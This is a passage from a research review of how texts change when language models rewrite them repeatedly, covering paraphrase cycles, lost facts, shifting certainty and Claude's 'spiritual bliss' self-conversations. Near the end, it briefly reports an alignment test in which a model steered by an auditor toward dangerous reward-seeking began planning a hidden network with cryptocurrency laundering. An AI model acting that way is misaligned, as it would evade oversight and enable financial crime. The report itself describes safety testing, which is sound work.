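These rates may be unreliable, because the paper elsewhere gives 25 to 30 generations as the time to converge without filtering, and some of the changes it measures hardly slow down. For example, the share of regular English verb forms rose by 0.02 in the first generation and by an average of 0.023 in each of the last three. At a rate of 0.18, the last increases would have been about a fifth the size of the first.

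Temperature is another reason not to apply these numbers to rewriting. Lower temperatures sped up the changes in Guo and colleagues' retraining chains, but higher temperatures strengthened attraction for two of the three instructions in Perez and colleagues' rewriting chains.

### Explanations that do without a prior

Perez and colleagues define an attractor as the fixed point of a recurrence, partly to avoid assuming that language models have priors in the way people do. Their definition is compatible with the Bayesian account, since the worked example has a fixed point at 0.8, but it also covers a spelling corrector, which has no beliefs. However, the definition can't be used to predict where a chain will settle without running at least part of it.

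A more mechanical explanation is that models tend to replace unlikely phrases with likely ones, so the next call reads a text that is already close to what it would have written. Rare words drop out and seldom return. This could explain why perplexity falls in paraphrase chains, meaning that each text is more predictable to the model than the last. This explanation doesn't require the model to infer anything about the text as a whole, and different starting texts could settle on different high-probability phrasings.

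Fine-tuning is a third source of convergence. Developers train chat models to be clear, polite and helpful, so each rewrite shifts the text slightly in that direction, and the shifts add up. This explains why the endpoints often sound like an assistant, but fine-tuning can't be the only cause of attractors, because the base models that Perez and colleagues tested had them too. Griffiths and Kalish's broad definition of the prior would count habits learned in fine-tuning as part of it. Under that definition, fine-tuning explains where the prior came from and isn't a competing explanation for convergence.

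These explanations can all be partly right, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from a posterior | Late texts resemble what the model writes with no informative source | The long-run mix of texts changes when more of each text is passed on |
| Picking the most probable hypothesis | Late texts are less varied than texts written without a source | Late texts are just as varied |
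| Reinforcement of likely wording | Convergence weakens when the chain selects less likely words | Convergence is just as strong with unlikely wording |
| Habits from fine-tuning | Base and fine-tuned versions settle in different places | Both versions settle in the same place |

The comparison with texts written from scratch is the most useful, because it could show that the Bayesian account is wrong. Griffiths and Kalish's theorem covers the data as well as the hypotheses. In the long run, learners produce what they would produce if each drew a hypothesis from its prior and wrote from that. Researchers could ask a model for many letters of complaint without giving it one to rewrite, then compare them with the letters at the end of long chains. The instructions for the two sets would have to be as similar as possible, since the instruction may be part of the prior.

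Limit cycles provide another test of whether rewriting chains behave like posterior sampling. Data generated from hypothesis A are, on average, evidence for A, so a learner who samples from the correct posterior can't reliably infer B from A's data and A from B's. A chain of such learners therefore can't settle into strict alternation, yet Wang and colleagues found paraphrases that alternate between two wordings. This is evidence against posterior sampling in their chains, although those chains passed on the most probable of ten candidates and so weren't sampling freely.

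### When there is no single endpoint

The theorem guarantees a single long-run distribution only if the chain can get from any state to any other. Griffiths and Kalish use the term "sink" for a state that a chain never leaves once it enters. A chain with several sinks ends in one of them, with odds that depend on where it started. In their example with two languages, both languages are sinks when they disagree about every object and speakers never make mistakes. A single example then identifies the language with certainty, so even a learner with a strong prior for the other language adopts it. GPT-4o-mini's coin chains have two sinks, all heads and all tails.

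Choosing words at random may not protect a language model from this. Almost any text has some tiny chance of appearing, but that chance may be too small to matter. With two states, each step multiplies the influence of the starting state by 1 minus the sum of the two switching probabilities. For the cheerful and grave stories at the beginning, that factor was 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6.

Now suppose that a story has a one-in-a-thousand chance of switching tone at each step, in either direction. The factor is then 0.998, so about 90% of the initial difference remains after fifty steps, and halving it takes nearly 350 steps. The starting tone eventually stops mattering, as the theory predicts, but a fifty-step run will show two separate basins.

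Perez and colleagues found two clusters of positivity scores with Llama3 models. These clusters may be only temporarily stable, in which case longer chains should occasionally jump from one to the other. If no jumps appear in several hundred steps, a user who plans to rewrite a document fifty times can treat the clusters as permanent.

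## Wording: why paraphrases begin to repeat

When a language model paraphrases its own paraphrases, it often ends up switching between two versions of the text. In the filibuster chain from Wang and colleagues, for example, senators were "dominating" the minority in the seventh round, "overpowering" it in the eighth and "dominating" it again in the ninth.

### Fifteen rounds of paraphrase

Wang and colleagues took 1,000 English sentences and 300 paragraphs from ten sources, including Yelp reviews, news stories and scientific writing. They added 400 Chinese sentences from Wikipedia and a machine-translation competition. Eight models paraphrased the English sentences and four paraphrased the Chinese ones, for 15 rounds each. As before, only the most probable of ten candidates went on to the next round.

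They compared texts by normalized edit distance. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, usually divided by the length of the longer text. Identical texts have a distance of 0, and texts with nothing in common have a distance of 1. Their 2-periodicity score is one minus the average distance between each text and the text two rounds earlier:

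score = 1 − average of d(text(t), text(t−2)), for t from 3 to the last round

Here is an invented chain of five rounds, with the distance counted in words to keep it simple:

1. The big dog ran home.
2. The large dog hurried home.
3. The big dog rushed home.
4. The large dog hurried home.
5. The big dog rushed home.

Versions 1 and 3 differ in one word out of five, a distance of 0.2. Versions 2 and 4 are identical, and so are versions 3 and 5. The average distance is about 0.07, so the score is 0.93.

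A high score doesn't prove that a chain alternates, because texts two rounds apart would also match if the model kept returning version 2 unchanged. Neighbouring versions must also differ, and in this chain they do, by two words out of five. Wang and colleagues checked this by comparing every round with every other. In every model they tested, the even rounds resembled one another, and so did the odd rounds.

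On the English sentences, Llama3-70B scored 0.60, Mistral-7B 0.71, Llama3-8B 0.72, GPT-4o 0.81, GPT-4o-mini 0.83 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. Qwen2.5-7B's score means that its texts two rounds apart differ by 14% on average. That average includes the first few rounds, before the chain has settled, so texts two rounds apart probably differ less in later rounds.

### Predictable in both directions

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. Language models read text in pieces, each a word or part of a word, and assign a probability to each piece given what came before. If these probabilities are p1 to pn, then

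perplexity = (p1 × p2 × … × pn)^(−1/n)

The perplexity is 4 if the model gives every piece a probability of 1/4, and 1 if it gives every piece a probability of 1.

Wang and colleagues calculated the perplexity of each paraphrase given the text it came from. They also calculated a reverse perplexity, which is how surprising the earlier text would be as a paraphrase of the later one. They measured the variety of the candidates in each round with the Vendi score, which can be read as the number of effectively different items in a set. Ten identical candidates score 1, and ten completely dissimilar ones score 10.

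Forward perplexity soon fell and levelled off. Reverse perplexity started high, because a person's wording is hard to guess from a model's paraphrase, and then dropped until it nearly matched forward perplexity. The candidate paraphrases also became less varied.

Falling perplexity and falling variety mean the model has fewer and fewer likely continuations, but both would also fall in a chain approaching a fixed point. The fall in reverse perplexity is better evidence of a cycle, because if the previous text is a very likely paraphrase of the current one, the model will probably write it again.

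Even so, exact repetition of a long text is unlikely. For paragraphs, Wang and colleagues report a perplexity of about 1.19, which corresponds to an average probability of 84% per piece. A model sampling at those probabilities would reproduce a given paragraph of a hundred pieces only about once in 36 million attempts, though it could easily produce something very similar.

Perplexity fell partly because the models mostly swapped synonyms after the first round, and a text that copies most of its source is easy to predict from that source. So these figures alone don't show that the wording became more typical of language models.

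*Voice Under Revision* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, although it covers only single rewrites. It used GPT-2 to score personal narratives before and after newer models rewrote them. Perplexity fell by 1.18 standard deviations with GPT-5.4, 0.44 with Claude Sonnet and 0.19 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Copying can't explain these drops, because the originals had no source text to copy from. Claude Sonnet also reduced the variation between narratives in 45 of 58 measures of style. These results show concentration after one rewrite, but the narratives could still be easy to match with their originals.

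### Why a reversible task favours two steps

Wang and colleagues argue that the cycle occurs because paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. A simple rule shows how this can produce exactly two alternating versions.

Suppose a model ranks all the phrasings of a sentence and always returns the highest-ranked one that differs from its input. Call the top two phrasings A and B. From any other starting phrasing, repeated rewriting produces A, then B, and continues to alternate between them because the model can't return the phrasing it was just given.

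If the model must avoid the last two versions instead of one, the rule predicts that it will rotate through its three highest-ranked paraphrases. Real models sample from probabilities instead of following a strict ranking, but when Wang and colleagues showed the model the previous paraphrase along with the current one and required something different from both, the texts began to repeat every three rounds.

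On paragraphs, paraphrasing scored 0.80. The four other tasks scored 0.83 for rewriting in simpler language, 0.86 for polishing, 0.65 for switching between informal and formal style, and 0.87 for translating between English and Chinese. The last two scores are weaker evidence than they look because the instructions alternated, so each text was meant to differ from the next in style or language. A high score on these tasks means only that the round trip had become stable.

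Each chain in these experiments started from a different sentence, so the results show that a chain returns to its own earlier versions, but not whether its starting wording affects which versions it repeats. Under the toy rule, two wordings of the same sentence would lead to the same pair, though the two chains might be on different members of it at any given step. Testing this would require starting chains from several human versions of each sentence.

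### Attempts to break the cycle

Changing the instruction had little effect on the cycle. Wang and colleagues picked one of four instructions at random in each round, but these asked the model to "paraphrase", "rephrase", "rewrite" or "polish" the text, which are nearly the same request. Alternating among GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B is a stronger test, and the cycle continued there too, which suggests that the models tend towards some of the same phrasings. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to as high as 1.5 made the texts differ more from one another but didn't remove the alternation, and higher temperatures produced nonsense.

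A longer instruction, which asked for varied vocabulary and sentence structure, had more effect, as did editing 5% of the text after each round.

| Change | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction demanding variety | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Inserting or deleting words at random | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapping words | 0.77 | 0.62 |

With the demanding instruction, texts two rounds apart still differed by only 0.33 on average, while a direct paraphrase differed from its source by 0.68. The model changed much of the text in each round, then undid many of those changes in the next. Synonyms had only a small effect, which we would expect if wordings close to A and B also lead back to them.

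To reduce repetition, Wang and colleagues recommend sampling several paraphrases in each round and passing on one at random. Choosing the least probable paraphrase also reduced repetition but lost more of the meaning. In a small test of whether variety is useful, they added paraphrases to the training data of a news classifier. Its accuracy was 84.4% with the least probable paraphrases, 83.8% with the most probable and 83.1% with none, but these differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

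If the candidates are independent draws, picking one at random is the same as asking for a single paraphrase, which is how people normally use these models. The main experiment instead kept the most probable of ten candidates, which made it more deterministic than ordinary use. Its scores therefore probably overstate how closely an ordinary chain repeats itself.

### Determinism and ordinary sampling

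Without randomness, some kind of repetition is certain. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves this for a model that keeps extending a text and always picks the most probable next piece, and the same argument covers rewriting. There are only finitely many texts below a given length, so a chain of rewrites must eventually return to a text it has already produced, after which it repeats the same sequence.

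The proof doesn't show how soon this happens. If a fixed rule mapped each of a million paraphrases to another chosen at random, a chain would take about 1,250 steps on average to return to an earlier paraphrase. Cycles of length two that appear within a few rounds therefore need another explanation, such as a strong bias toward a few phrasings.

*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) compared the deterministic setting with ordinary sampling. Four models rephrased the opening sentences of 450 documents from literature, film scripts and BBC news, each fifty times in succession. When the models always chose the most probable next token, chains typically reached a fixed point or a short cycle after a few steps. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, alternated between the verbs "begin" and "start" before the phrase "with a prologue".

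With sampling, however, GPT-4o-mini produced 24 to 31 distinct sentences per chain in fifty rounds, depending on the source. The chains then continued to 500 rounds. In the last fifty, 66% to 76% of them still produced at least one sentence they had not produced before, and only 5% to 11% had narrowed to three sentences or fewer.

The chains did keep returning to earlier sentences. Geng and colleagues fitted a Markov model to the first half of each long chain. A core of about ten recurring sentences accounted for 62% to 74% of the model's long-run probability. But this long-run distribution predicted the second half of the chain less well than the raw frequencies from the first half did, and they concluded that the chains had not settled even after 500 rounds.

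This doesn't directly contradict Wang and colleagues, because the two groups measure repetition differently. Geng and colleagues count a sentence as new if a single character has changed, while Wang and colleagues' 2-periodicity score can be high even if no text repeats exactly. The difference is largest for paragraphs, where Geng and colleagues often saw individual sentences recur but rarely the whole text. Scoring their sampled chains by edit distance would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measure and how much from keeping the most probable of ten candidates.

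Like Wang and colleagues, they found that mixing didn't eliminate repetition. Some sentences still recurred when GPT-4o-mini alternated with the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash. Alternating instructions produced more distinct sentences, but some still repeated.

### When the instruction allows the text to stay the same

Under the toy rule, the rewrites cycle only because the model must change the text each time. If it could return its input unchanged, it would reach the phrasing it ranks highest and keep returning it.

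In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested an instruction of this kind. They had GPT-5.5 revise each of 50 abstracts from a machine-learning conference ten times, and told it to leave already optimal sentences unchanged and avoid needless synonyms. At temperature 0, every chain eventually returned an abstract unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default temperature, 94% of chains did.

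These resting points were not always permanent. At the default temperature, only 56% of chains left the text unchanged in the tenth round, so some had started changing it again. At temperature 0, the figure was 92%. A fully deterministic model could never leave a fixed point, so a little randomness must have remained even at that setting.

The abstracts also kept most of their starting wording. Wu and colleagues fitted a curve to the average edit size at the default temperature. The part of the curve above a small floor shrinks by about 60% per round, so the chains settled quickly. The edits over ten rounds add up to roughly 17% of the text. The abstracts may still converge toward a common style, but we can't detect that from edit distances between successive versions of one abstract.

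Code shows both kinds of behaviour. Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, had GPT-5.1 revise each of 230 pieces of Java code for readability five times. The model made large changes at first and then few, even when the researchers had removed the comments or replaced the names with meaningless ones. However, instructions that focused on naming could make it rename things back and forth. The model may have taken a request for better names as a reason to change names that were already good.

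Some instructions may prevent the text from settling at all. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Nicolas Tacheny ran two chains of fifty rounds with a small DeepSeek model, both starting from a sentence about music connecting people across cultures and generations. In one chain, he asked the model to make the wording slightly more fluent while keeping exactly the same meaning. In the other, he asked it to summarize the text and then negate the summary's main idea "in an abstract way".

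He compared embeddings on a similarity scale adjusted to match human judgments, where 1 means the same meaning. In the fluency chain, the average similarity between neighbouring texts was above 0.85, and similarity to the starting sentence levelled off near 0.75. The wording still kept changing. The sentence grew from 11 words to 27, and "generations" became "time zones" by the end. In the negation chain, the average similarity between neighbouring texts was below 0.5, and similarity to the starting sentence was mostly below 0.2.

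Tacheny saw no cycles in either chain, but his method could easily have missed them. Two paraphrases that differ only in synonyms have nearly the same embedding, so a chain that alternated between them would appear not to change. His search for clusters also required each text to resemble the one before it. A chain that switched perfectly between a claim and its opposite would fail that requirement in every round, so the method would classify it as having no stable pattern.

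## Facts, certainty and viewpoints: what survives being passed on

A chain can settle into stable wording after losing most of the facts it started with. Ghafouri and Ferrara ran five studies of such losses, covering facts, certainty, viewpoints, political arguments and emotion. All five used Gemini 3.0 Flash, chains of 100 steps and 100 runs for each condition. At every step, they told the model to pass on "the important parts" to the next AI agent. After step 100, one extra call rewrote the message for a human reader.

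Asking a model for the important parts of a text implies asking for a shorter one, so the results depend on this request as well as on what the model treats as important. A chain told to preserve everything might behave differently.

### A news story after a hundred steps

To study facts, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote a 195-word news story about a plan to renovate three libraries in Riverside, and tracked 26 details such as names, sums, dates and quotations. On average, 8.8 details remained after 100 steps, and most of the loss came in the first 20. The text shrank to about 50 words, losing words slightly faster than tracked details. The original had one detail for every 7.5 words, and the final version had one for every 5.7.

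The instruction may explain why the losses level off. Once a message contains only what the model selects as important, asking for the important parts again removes little.

Some details lasted much longer than others. The place name "Riverside" survived in every run, the city council in half, the dates in 35% and the result of the council's vote in 30%. Most percentages, quotations and claims disappeared. Half of the hedges, the phrases that mark a statement as uncertain, were gone after one rewrite. But the story had only one place name and two hedges, so a different story might give a different ranking.

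The study also can't test forgetting, because it used only one story. The runs ended with similar numbers of details, which is a kind of concentration, but the final texts were still recognizably about libraries in Riverside.

Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the chains delete information without replacing it, because the texts got much shorter while staying fairly close in meaning to the original. However, the final version they showed to human readers contains new errors. In the original, a councilman who opposed the library project called its timeline unrealistic and mentioned a 2019 parks project that had gone 40% over budget. The final version omits the councilman and says the library project itself faces "potential budget overruns of up to 40%". A search for "40%" would count that detail as preserved. The final version also changes the start of construction from "January" to January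 2024.

In one chain from the emotion study, repeated requests for the important parts made a short text longer. The original was a 37-word post by someone moving to Seattle for a new job. The final version has 60 words. It adds a search for housing near the light rail line and an "Immersion" phase of onboarding, and it changes the person's last day in the old job to the first day in the new one.

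### When the instruction is to keep everything

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B translate 450 English documents into another language and back, 100 times in a row, with instructions to preserve all of the original meaning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then split each new version into small claims and checked them against the original. This check catches invented or altered claims, including changes in meaning that the count of surviving details in the Riverside story can miss. Unlike that count, it can miss omissions.

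Translating through French, German or Dutch did little damage. Thai was the worst of the six languages, and Mistral-7B lost more than Llama-3.1-8B. In one Thai chain, the original story was about a lorry driver fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds, it was about a bus fined $50,000. After a hundred, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a large rock, followed by an explosion. The number 50,000 remained in every round, but like the 40% in the library story, it came to refer to something else.

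When every round went through both French and Thai, with Llama or Mistral chosen at random for each translation, the original supported only about 6% of the claims after ten rounds and 4% after a hundred. Any document that has lost nearly all its facts scores close to zero, so similar low scores don't show that the documents have become more alike.

Mohamed and colleagues also had models rephrase 30 news articles 100 times. The texts quickly moved away from the original wording. They lost facts more steadily, and this loss did not clearly level off by the end. Mixing models made both effects worse. The Riverside chains stabilized after about 20 steps, but they used different models, instructions and measures.

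Lowering the temperature helped preserve facts. When Llama translated through French, factual accuracy at a temperature near zero dipped in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. This makes sense because a nearly deterministic chain soon starts repeating itself, and a text that repeats exactly can't lose more facts. A detailed instruction not to add, omit or change anything also helped. Each test used 30 documents and one fairly small model, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to current models. More recently, *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) still reported a loss in all six models it tested when agents passed on what they had worked out.

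### Details that people also like to pass on

An early experiment suggests that models and people favour some of the same details. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave ChatGPT material that psychologists had used in transmission chains with people. They asked it to summarize and shorten each text, usually for three steps, and ran five chains per experiment.

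ChatGPT was more likely to keep information that fitted gender stereotypes, described something negative or threatening, or concerned social relationships. For example, in a story about a flight to Australia, a man took an old woman's bag, which could have been help or theft. Summaries that resolved the ambiguity mostly treated it as theft, as people had done.

Unlike people, ChatGPT favoured details that fitted stereotypes from the first step. In the human chains, details that contradicted stereotypes survived better at first, and the stereotypical ones prevailed only later. Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute ChatGPT's biases to its training text, which contains a lot of what people like to pass on.

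Most of the change came in the first summary, so for this model a single step would have been enough to reveal the biases. The experiments used the January 2023 version of ChatGPT and did not compare different instructions, so they provide little evidence about current models.

A rewrite can keep bad news and drop angry language, so a preference for negative events is compatible with the loss of toxicity in Perez and colleagues' chains. The final Riverside text, for instance, ends with a calm warning about delays and cost overruns.

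### Why hedges vanish while overconfident texts soften

Ghafouri and Ferrara say the loss of hedges from the Riverside story suggests "certainty inflation", in which tentative claims turn into firm ones. In their study of artificial sweeteners, however, the ten starting texts had average assertiveness scores from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and all of them moved toward about 4.4, so the most confident texts became less confident.

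The two results are compatible because the Riverside study checked whether two particular hedges survived, while the sweetener study scored the overall tone of a text. A rewrite can drop "likely to increase" and still sound cautious by adding "potential" elsewhere, as the final Riverside text did.

Rewriting can also remove expressions of certainty as easily as hedges. One very assertive text called the benefits of sweeteners an "irrefutable fact". The version readers saw after the chain of rewrites says only that people use sweeteners to help reduce calories and manage their weight. It contains no hedges, but it is less assertive because the emphatic wording is gone. If rewriting removes both "perhaps" and "undeniably", it makes tentative texts firmer and emphatic ones milder.

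The three or so most assertive texts lost an average of 2.27 points, while the two most hedged gained 1.70. Ghafouri and Ferrara infer that the model penalizes overconfidence more heavily than hedging. But a text that starts at 7.2 is 2.8 points from the attractor, and one that starts at 2.4 is 2.0 points away. If both cover the same share of the distance, the assertive text moves further, which would explain the difference without an extra penalty.

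The chains erased almost all of the differences in assertiveness. The more assertive half ended at 4.54 and the more tentative half at 4.29. The paper also reports a 98.5% fall in variance, but this is essentially the 87.5% fall in range expressed in squared units, since the range shrank to 0.125 of its original size and 0.125 squared is about 0.016.

The texts kept more of their content than of their original assertiveness. One hedged text had called any link between sweeteners and weight hypothetical. In the version that readers saw after the chain, "recent research" suggests that sweeteners may not work as well as people hope, because people make up for the saved calories by eating more later. The assertive text ended as a mild recommendation of sweeteners. An observer could easily tell these two endpoints apart, even if they had the same assertiveness score. So an agent's notes could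 lose all trace of the original's confidence and still depend on which conclusion it favoured.

### Other models more often raise certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested five models from different developers on sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. They used GPT-5.4-mini to judge whether each rewrite or its source expressed more certainty. In a check with 129 annotators, its judgments matched the average human view better than a typical annotator's did. The annotators often disagreed, which shows how hard certainty is to measure.

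Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. They could still be moving sentences toward a middle level of certainty, if most real sentences start below it. The sweetener texts included claims of "mathematical fact", which are rare in scientific papers and leave far more room for softening.

However, the imbalance remained when Belem and colleagues compared equal numbers of tentative and confident sentences. On the scientific sentences, four of the five models raised certainty in 50% to 75% of the tentative ones and lowered it in 20% to 50% of the confident ones. Two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also raised certainty in about 20% of the sentences that were already confident, which a simple pull toward the middle would not produce. Belem and colleagues counted how often certainty changed, not by how much, so we can't calculate an attractor's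 position from their results.

In chains of five paraphrases, certainty in the scientific sentences changed mostly at the first step, but in the radiology sentences it kept rising. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain than the original after one step and 40% after five, while the share that became less certain stayed roughly flat. Radiology reports contain more hedges for later rewrites to remove, but the experiments don't establish that this caused the rise.

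Telling the models to preserve certainty made increases and decreases about equally common, but around 40% of rewrites still changed how certain the text was. Average certainty can therefore stay constant even when many individual rewrites get it wrong. Setting the temperature to zero made single rewrites less faithful to the original's certainty, although a low temperature had protected facts in Mohamed and colleagues' translation chains. A low temperature may thus help preserve facts but make errors in certainty worse.

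Scoring may also explain some of the differences between the studies. Belem and colleagues compared texts in pairs because older automated scorers, which rate one text at a time, missed subtle changes. Ghafouri and Ferrara rated texts one at a time, following *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024), which had trained a version of GPT-4o for this task and compared its ratings with human perceptions.

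### Viewpoints become headings

For their study of viewpoints, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote a balanced text on how organizations should manage personal data. It described three perspectives, one focused on the benefits of access, one on the risks to privacy and one on the need for trust. The final version that readers saw was a numbered list of trade-offs, with headings such as "Trust vs. Effectiveness". It kept the topics but no longer presented them as views that people hold and argue for.

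On average, 0.91 of the three perspectives remained after 100 steps. A perspective counted as present if the text contained at least two of its keywords, so this measures topics more than arguments. The share of texts that acknowledged a trade-off fell from 100% to 59%.

Framework language (words such as "pillars" and "dimensions") rose by 74% per hundred words. This rate can rise even if the number of such words falls. For example, a text that shrinks to a third of its length but keeps 58% of its framework words shows a 74% increase. The numbered lists and bullet points are better evidence that the model added structure, because the original had none and the final texts had 1.13 on average.

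A language model also scored each text from 1 (presents people's views) to 5 (presents a framework). The average rose from 1.33 to 3.29, but the final scores had a standard deviation of 1.88. The largest possible standard deviation with that average is 1.98, which occurs when every text scores either 1 or 5. The chains therefore probably split into two groups, with few ending near the average. Somewhat more than half probably ended as frameworks, and most of the others hardly changed in this respect.

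Scoring errors are unlikely to explain the whole split, because the scores for the text that started every chain had a standard deviation of only 0.65. There may be two attractors, or chains may switch between two forms. Both explanations are also possible for the two clusters of positivity scores in the Llama3 chains.

Advocacy rose only from 1.04 to 1.88 on another 1-to-5 scale, so on average the texts changed more in form than in neutrality. But the final standard deviation was 1.46, which suggests a minority of texts became strongly prescriptive. The scale measures how prescriptive a text is, not which side it favours.

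### Do strong arguments survive better?

In their study of political arguments, Ghafouri and Ferrara tested opposing sides more directly. They wrote one text on housing and another on whether a university should host a controversial speaker, each with a strong and a weak argument for each side. They based the strength ratings on earlier research with people and checked them with a language model.

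After 100 steps, arguments for the proposals had kept 19% of their key terms and arguments against them 20%, so neither side had a clear advantage. Strong arguments had kept 25% and weak ones 14%. When each argument went through a chain alone, this gap roughly halved for the housing proposal and slightly reversed for the one about the speaker. The researchers conclude that models filter out weak arguments when several compete for space.

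The scoring may account for much of this gap. In the speaker debate, the final text that readers saw only lists "Free Expression, Educational Value, Physical Safety, and Institutional Reputation" as four pillars and says they need balancing. Each argument has eight key terms. "Free Expression" matches two of the terms for free speech, "free expression" and "expression", and "Physical Safety" matches two of the terms for safety, "physical safety" and "safety". "Educational Value" matches only "educational", and "Institutional Reputation" matches only "reputation", unless the scoring also counted "reputation" as a variant of "reputational".

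The two strong arguments each score 2 out of 8 and the two weak ones each score 1 out of 8, although the text treats all four alike. The gap of 12.5 percentage points is close to the average of 13.3 for this debate. The strong arguments always came first and third in the original text, so their position may have raised their scores. Shuffling the order and giving each argument equally distinctive key terms would be a fairer test.

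### Emotion, and rewriting for a human reader

Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five versions of a post about leaving a job and moving to Seattle. A language model rated each version's emotional intensity from 1 to 7.

| Starting post | Intensity at the start | Intensity after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain announcement | 2.30 | 1.06 |
| Mildly warm | 3.16 | 1.83 |
| Excited, with mixed feelings | 4.02 | 3.17 |
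| Thrilled and terrified | 5.05 | 1.50 |
| Shaking and overwhelmed | 6.75 | 3.65 |

Every post became calmer, but the endpoints converged less than they had for certainty. The range of the averages fell only from 4.45 to 2.59, and the fourth post ended calmer than the second. A straight line fitted to these five rows has a slope of about 0.46 and implies an attractor near 0.5, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1. Something else about each post must have influenced where it ended.

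In another set of chains, each post expressed a single emotion. A language model still recognized the original emotion in 96% of the final texts for anxiety, 94% for anger and 89% for joy. Hope survived in only 32%, and most of the other hopeful posts were labelled as joy. Disgust survived in 4%, and 61% of the disgusted posts were labelled as hopeful. The model had to choose one of the five emotions, with no neutral option, so some of these "hopeful" texts may have been flat reports about a new job.

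The extra step for a human reader changed anxiety and anger more than the previous hundred steps had. Anxiety fell from 96% to 27% and anger from 94% to 59%, with most of the lost cases becoming hope. The same step barely changed the number of facts in the Riverside story, which went from 8.7 to 8.8. An agent that stores its notes in one form and presents them to its user in another could therefore change their tone when it presents them, even if the stored notes were stable.

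### What human readers notice

To test how these changes affect people, Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 readers for each type of content. Some read the original, and others read a version produced by the 100 steps and the final rewrite. Each test used only one such version per original, so the results may not apply to the other endpoints.

Readers of the original library story answered 81% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the final version. The gap mostly reflects what the text contained, not how well people understood or remembered it. The final version left out the number of new jobs and the councilman who doubted the timeline, which two of the four questions asked about. Only 2% and 1% of its readers answered these correctly, compared with 78% and 88% for the questions about the two facts that survived. On the jobs question, readers could choose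 "This information was not provided", which was true of the final version but counted as wrong.

Readers did notice that something was missing. On a scale from 1 to 7, their rating of whether they had enough information fell from 3.49 to 2.86. For the campus debate, agreement that the text was fair to both sides fell from 6.46 to 4.46. Support for hosting the speaker hardly changed, but readers became less confident in their opinion.

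The sweetener texts, by contrast, became more credible. The hedged one rose from 3.78 to 4.42, and the assertive one from 3.42 to 4.31. Ghafouri and Ferrara warn that polished texts could earn more trust than they deserve. But the originals were unusually awkward. The hedged one was full of phrases like "perhaps theoretically possible", and the assertive one presented its claims as "beyond question", so almost any plain version might have seemed more credible. Comparing them with the moderate texts from the same set of ten would show whether the chain itself made the writing more convincing.

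## Topics that copies of one model drift toward

When Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other without a task, they usually discussed consciousness, then thanked each other at length, and finally exchanged spiritual phrases or fell silent. Anthropic called this final state a "spiritual bliss" attractor in the model's May 2025 system card, a report on the tests a developer runs around a release. Unlike in a transmission chain, each copy could see the full conversation, so topics raised early remained visible.

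### Two copies of Claude Opus 4

The prompts were minimal, for example "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies quickly began discussing consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence. They then expressed profuse gratitude, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity. Late messages were often blank or contained Sanskrit or emojis. The copies almost never mentioned supernatural beings, and many of the themes resembled Buddhist ones.

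Other accounts often merge these stages. The essay *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* reports that about 100% of conversations reach the spiritual state, but the card gives 90% to 100% only for the turn to philosophy and "most" for the spiritual stage. The higher figure may still be roughly right, since Kyle Fish, who ran such experiments at Anthropic, recalls in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that basically all of the conversations went through every stage.

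Anthropic also counted words and emojis in 200 conversations of 30 turns. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, 96 times on average, or about three times per turn. "Eternal" and "dance" each appeared in at least 99% of conversations, and "love" in 95%. Emoji use varied more. The most widespread emoji, a circling star, appeared in 65.5% of conversations, and folded hands appeared in 42.5%. The spiral emoji appeared 15 times per conversation on average, but one conversation contained 2,725 spirals, about 91% of the total.

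When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually stopped before the conversation turned spiritual, and without using emojis or silence. The bliss state may therefore result partly from forcing a finished conversation to continue. People also thank each other before parting, and a model that has to reply to a goodbye has little to add except another one.

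The state also appeared in automated alignment tests that gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of these interactions reached it within 50 turns. In one, an auditor tried to get the model to pursue rewards in dangerous ways. The model began by planning a hidden network with cryptocurrency laundering and ended with short lines about a gateless gate and a pathless path.

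The open-ended conversations all began with similar invitations, so they show that topics concentrate, but not that the copies would forget a different starting topic. The tests with tasks are better evidence about forgetting. Only 13% of them reached the state within 50 turns, while most open-ended conversations reached it within 30, so the start probably still mattered a great deal. This comparison is rough because the tests with tasks also replaced the second copy, which had no goal, with an auditor that had its own.

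### Later Claude models

The topic changed in later models. For the 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of seven models. The shares below come from two pages of an unofficial online summary of that card, *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* and, for Mythos Preview, *Section 7*.

| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
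| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | about 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | about 35% |
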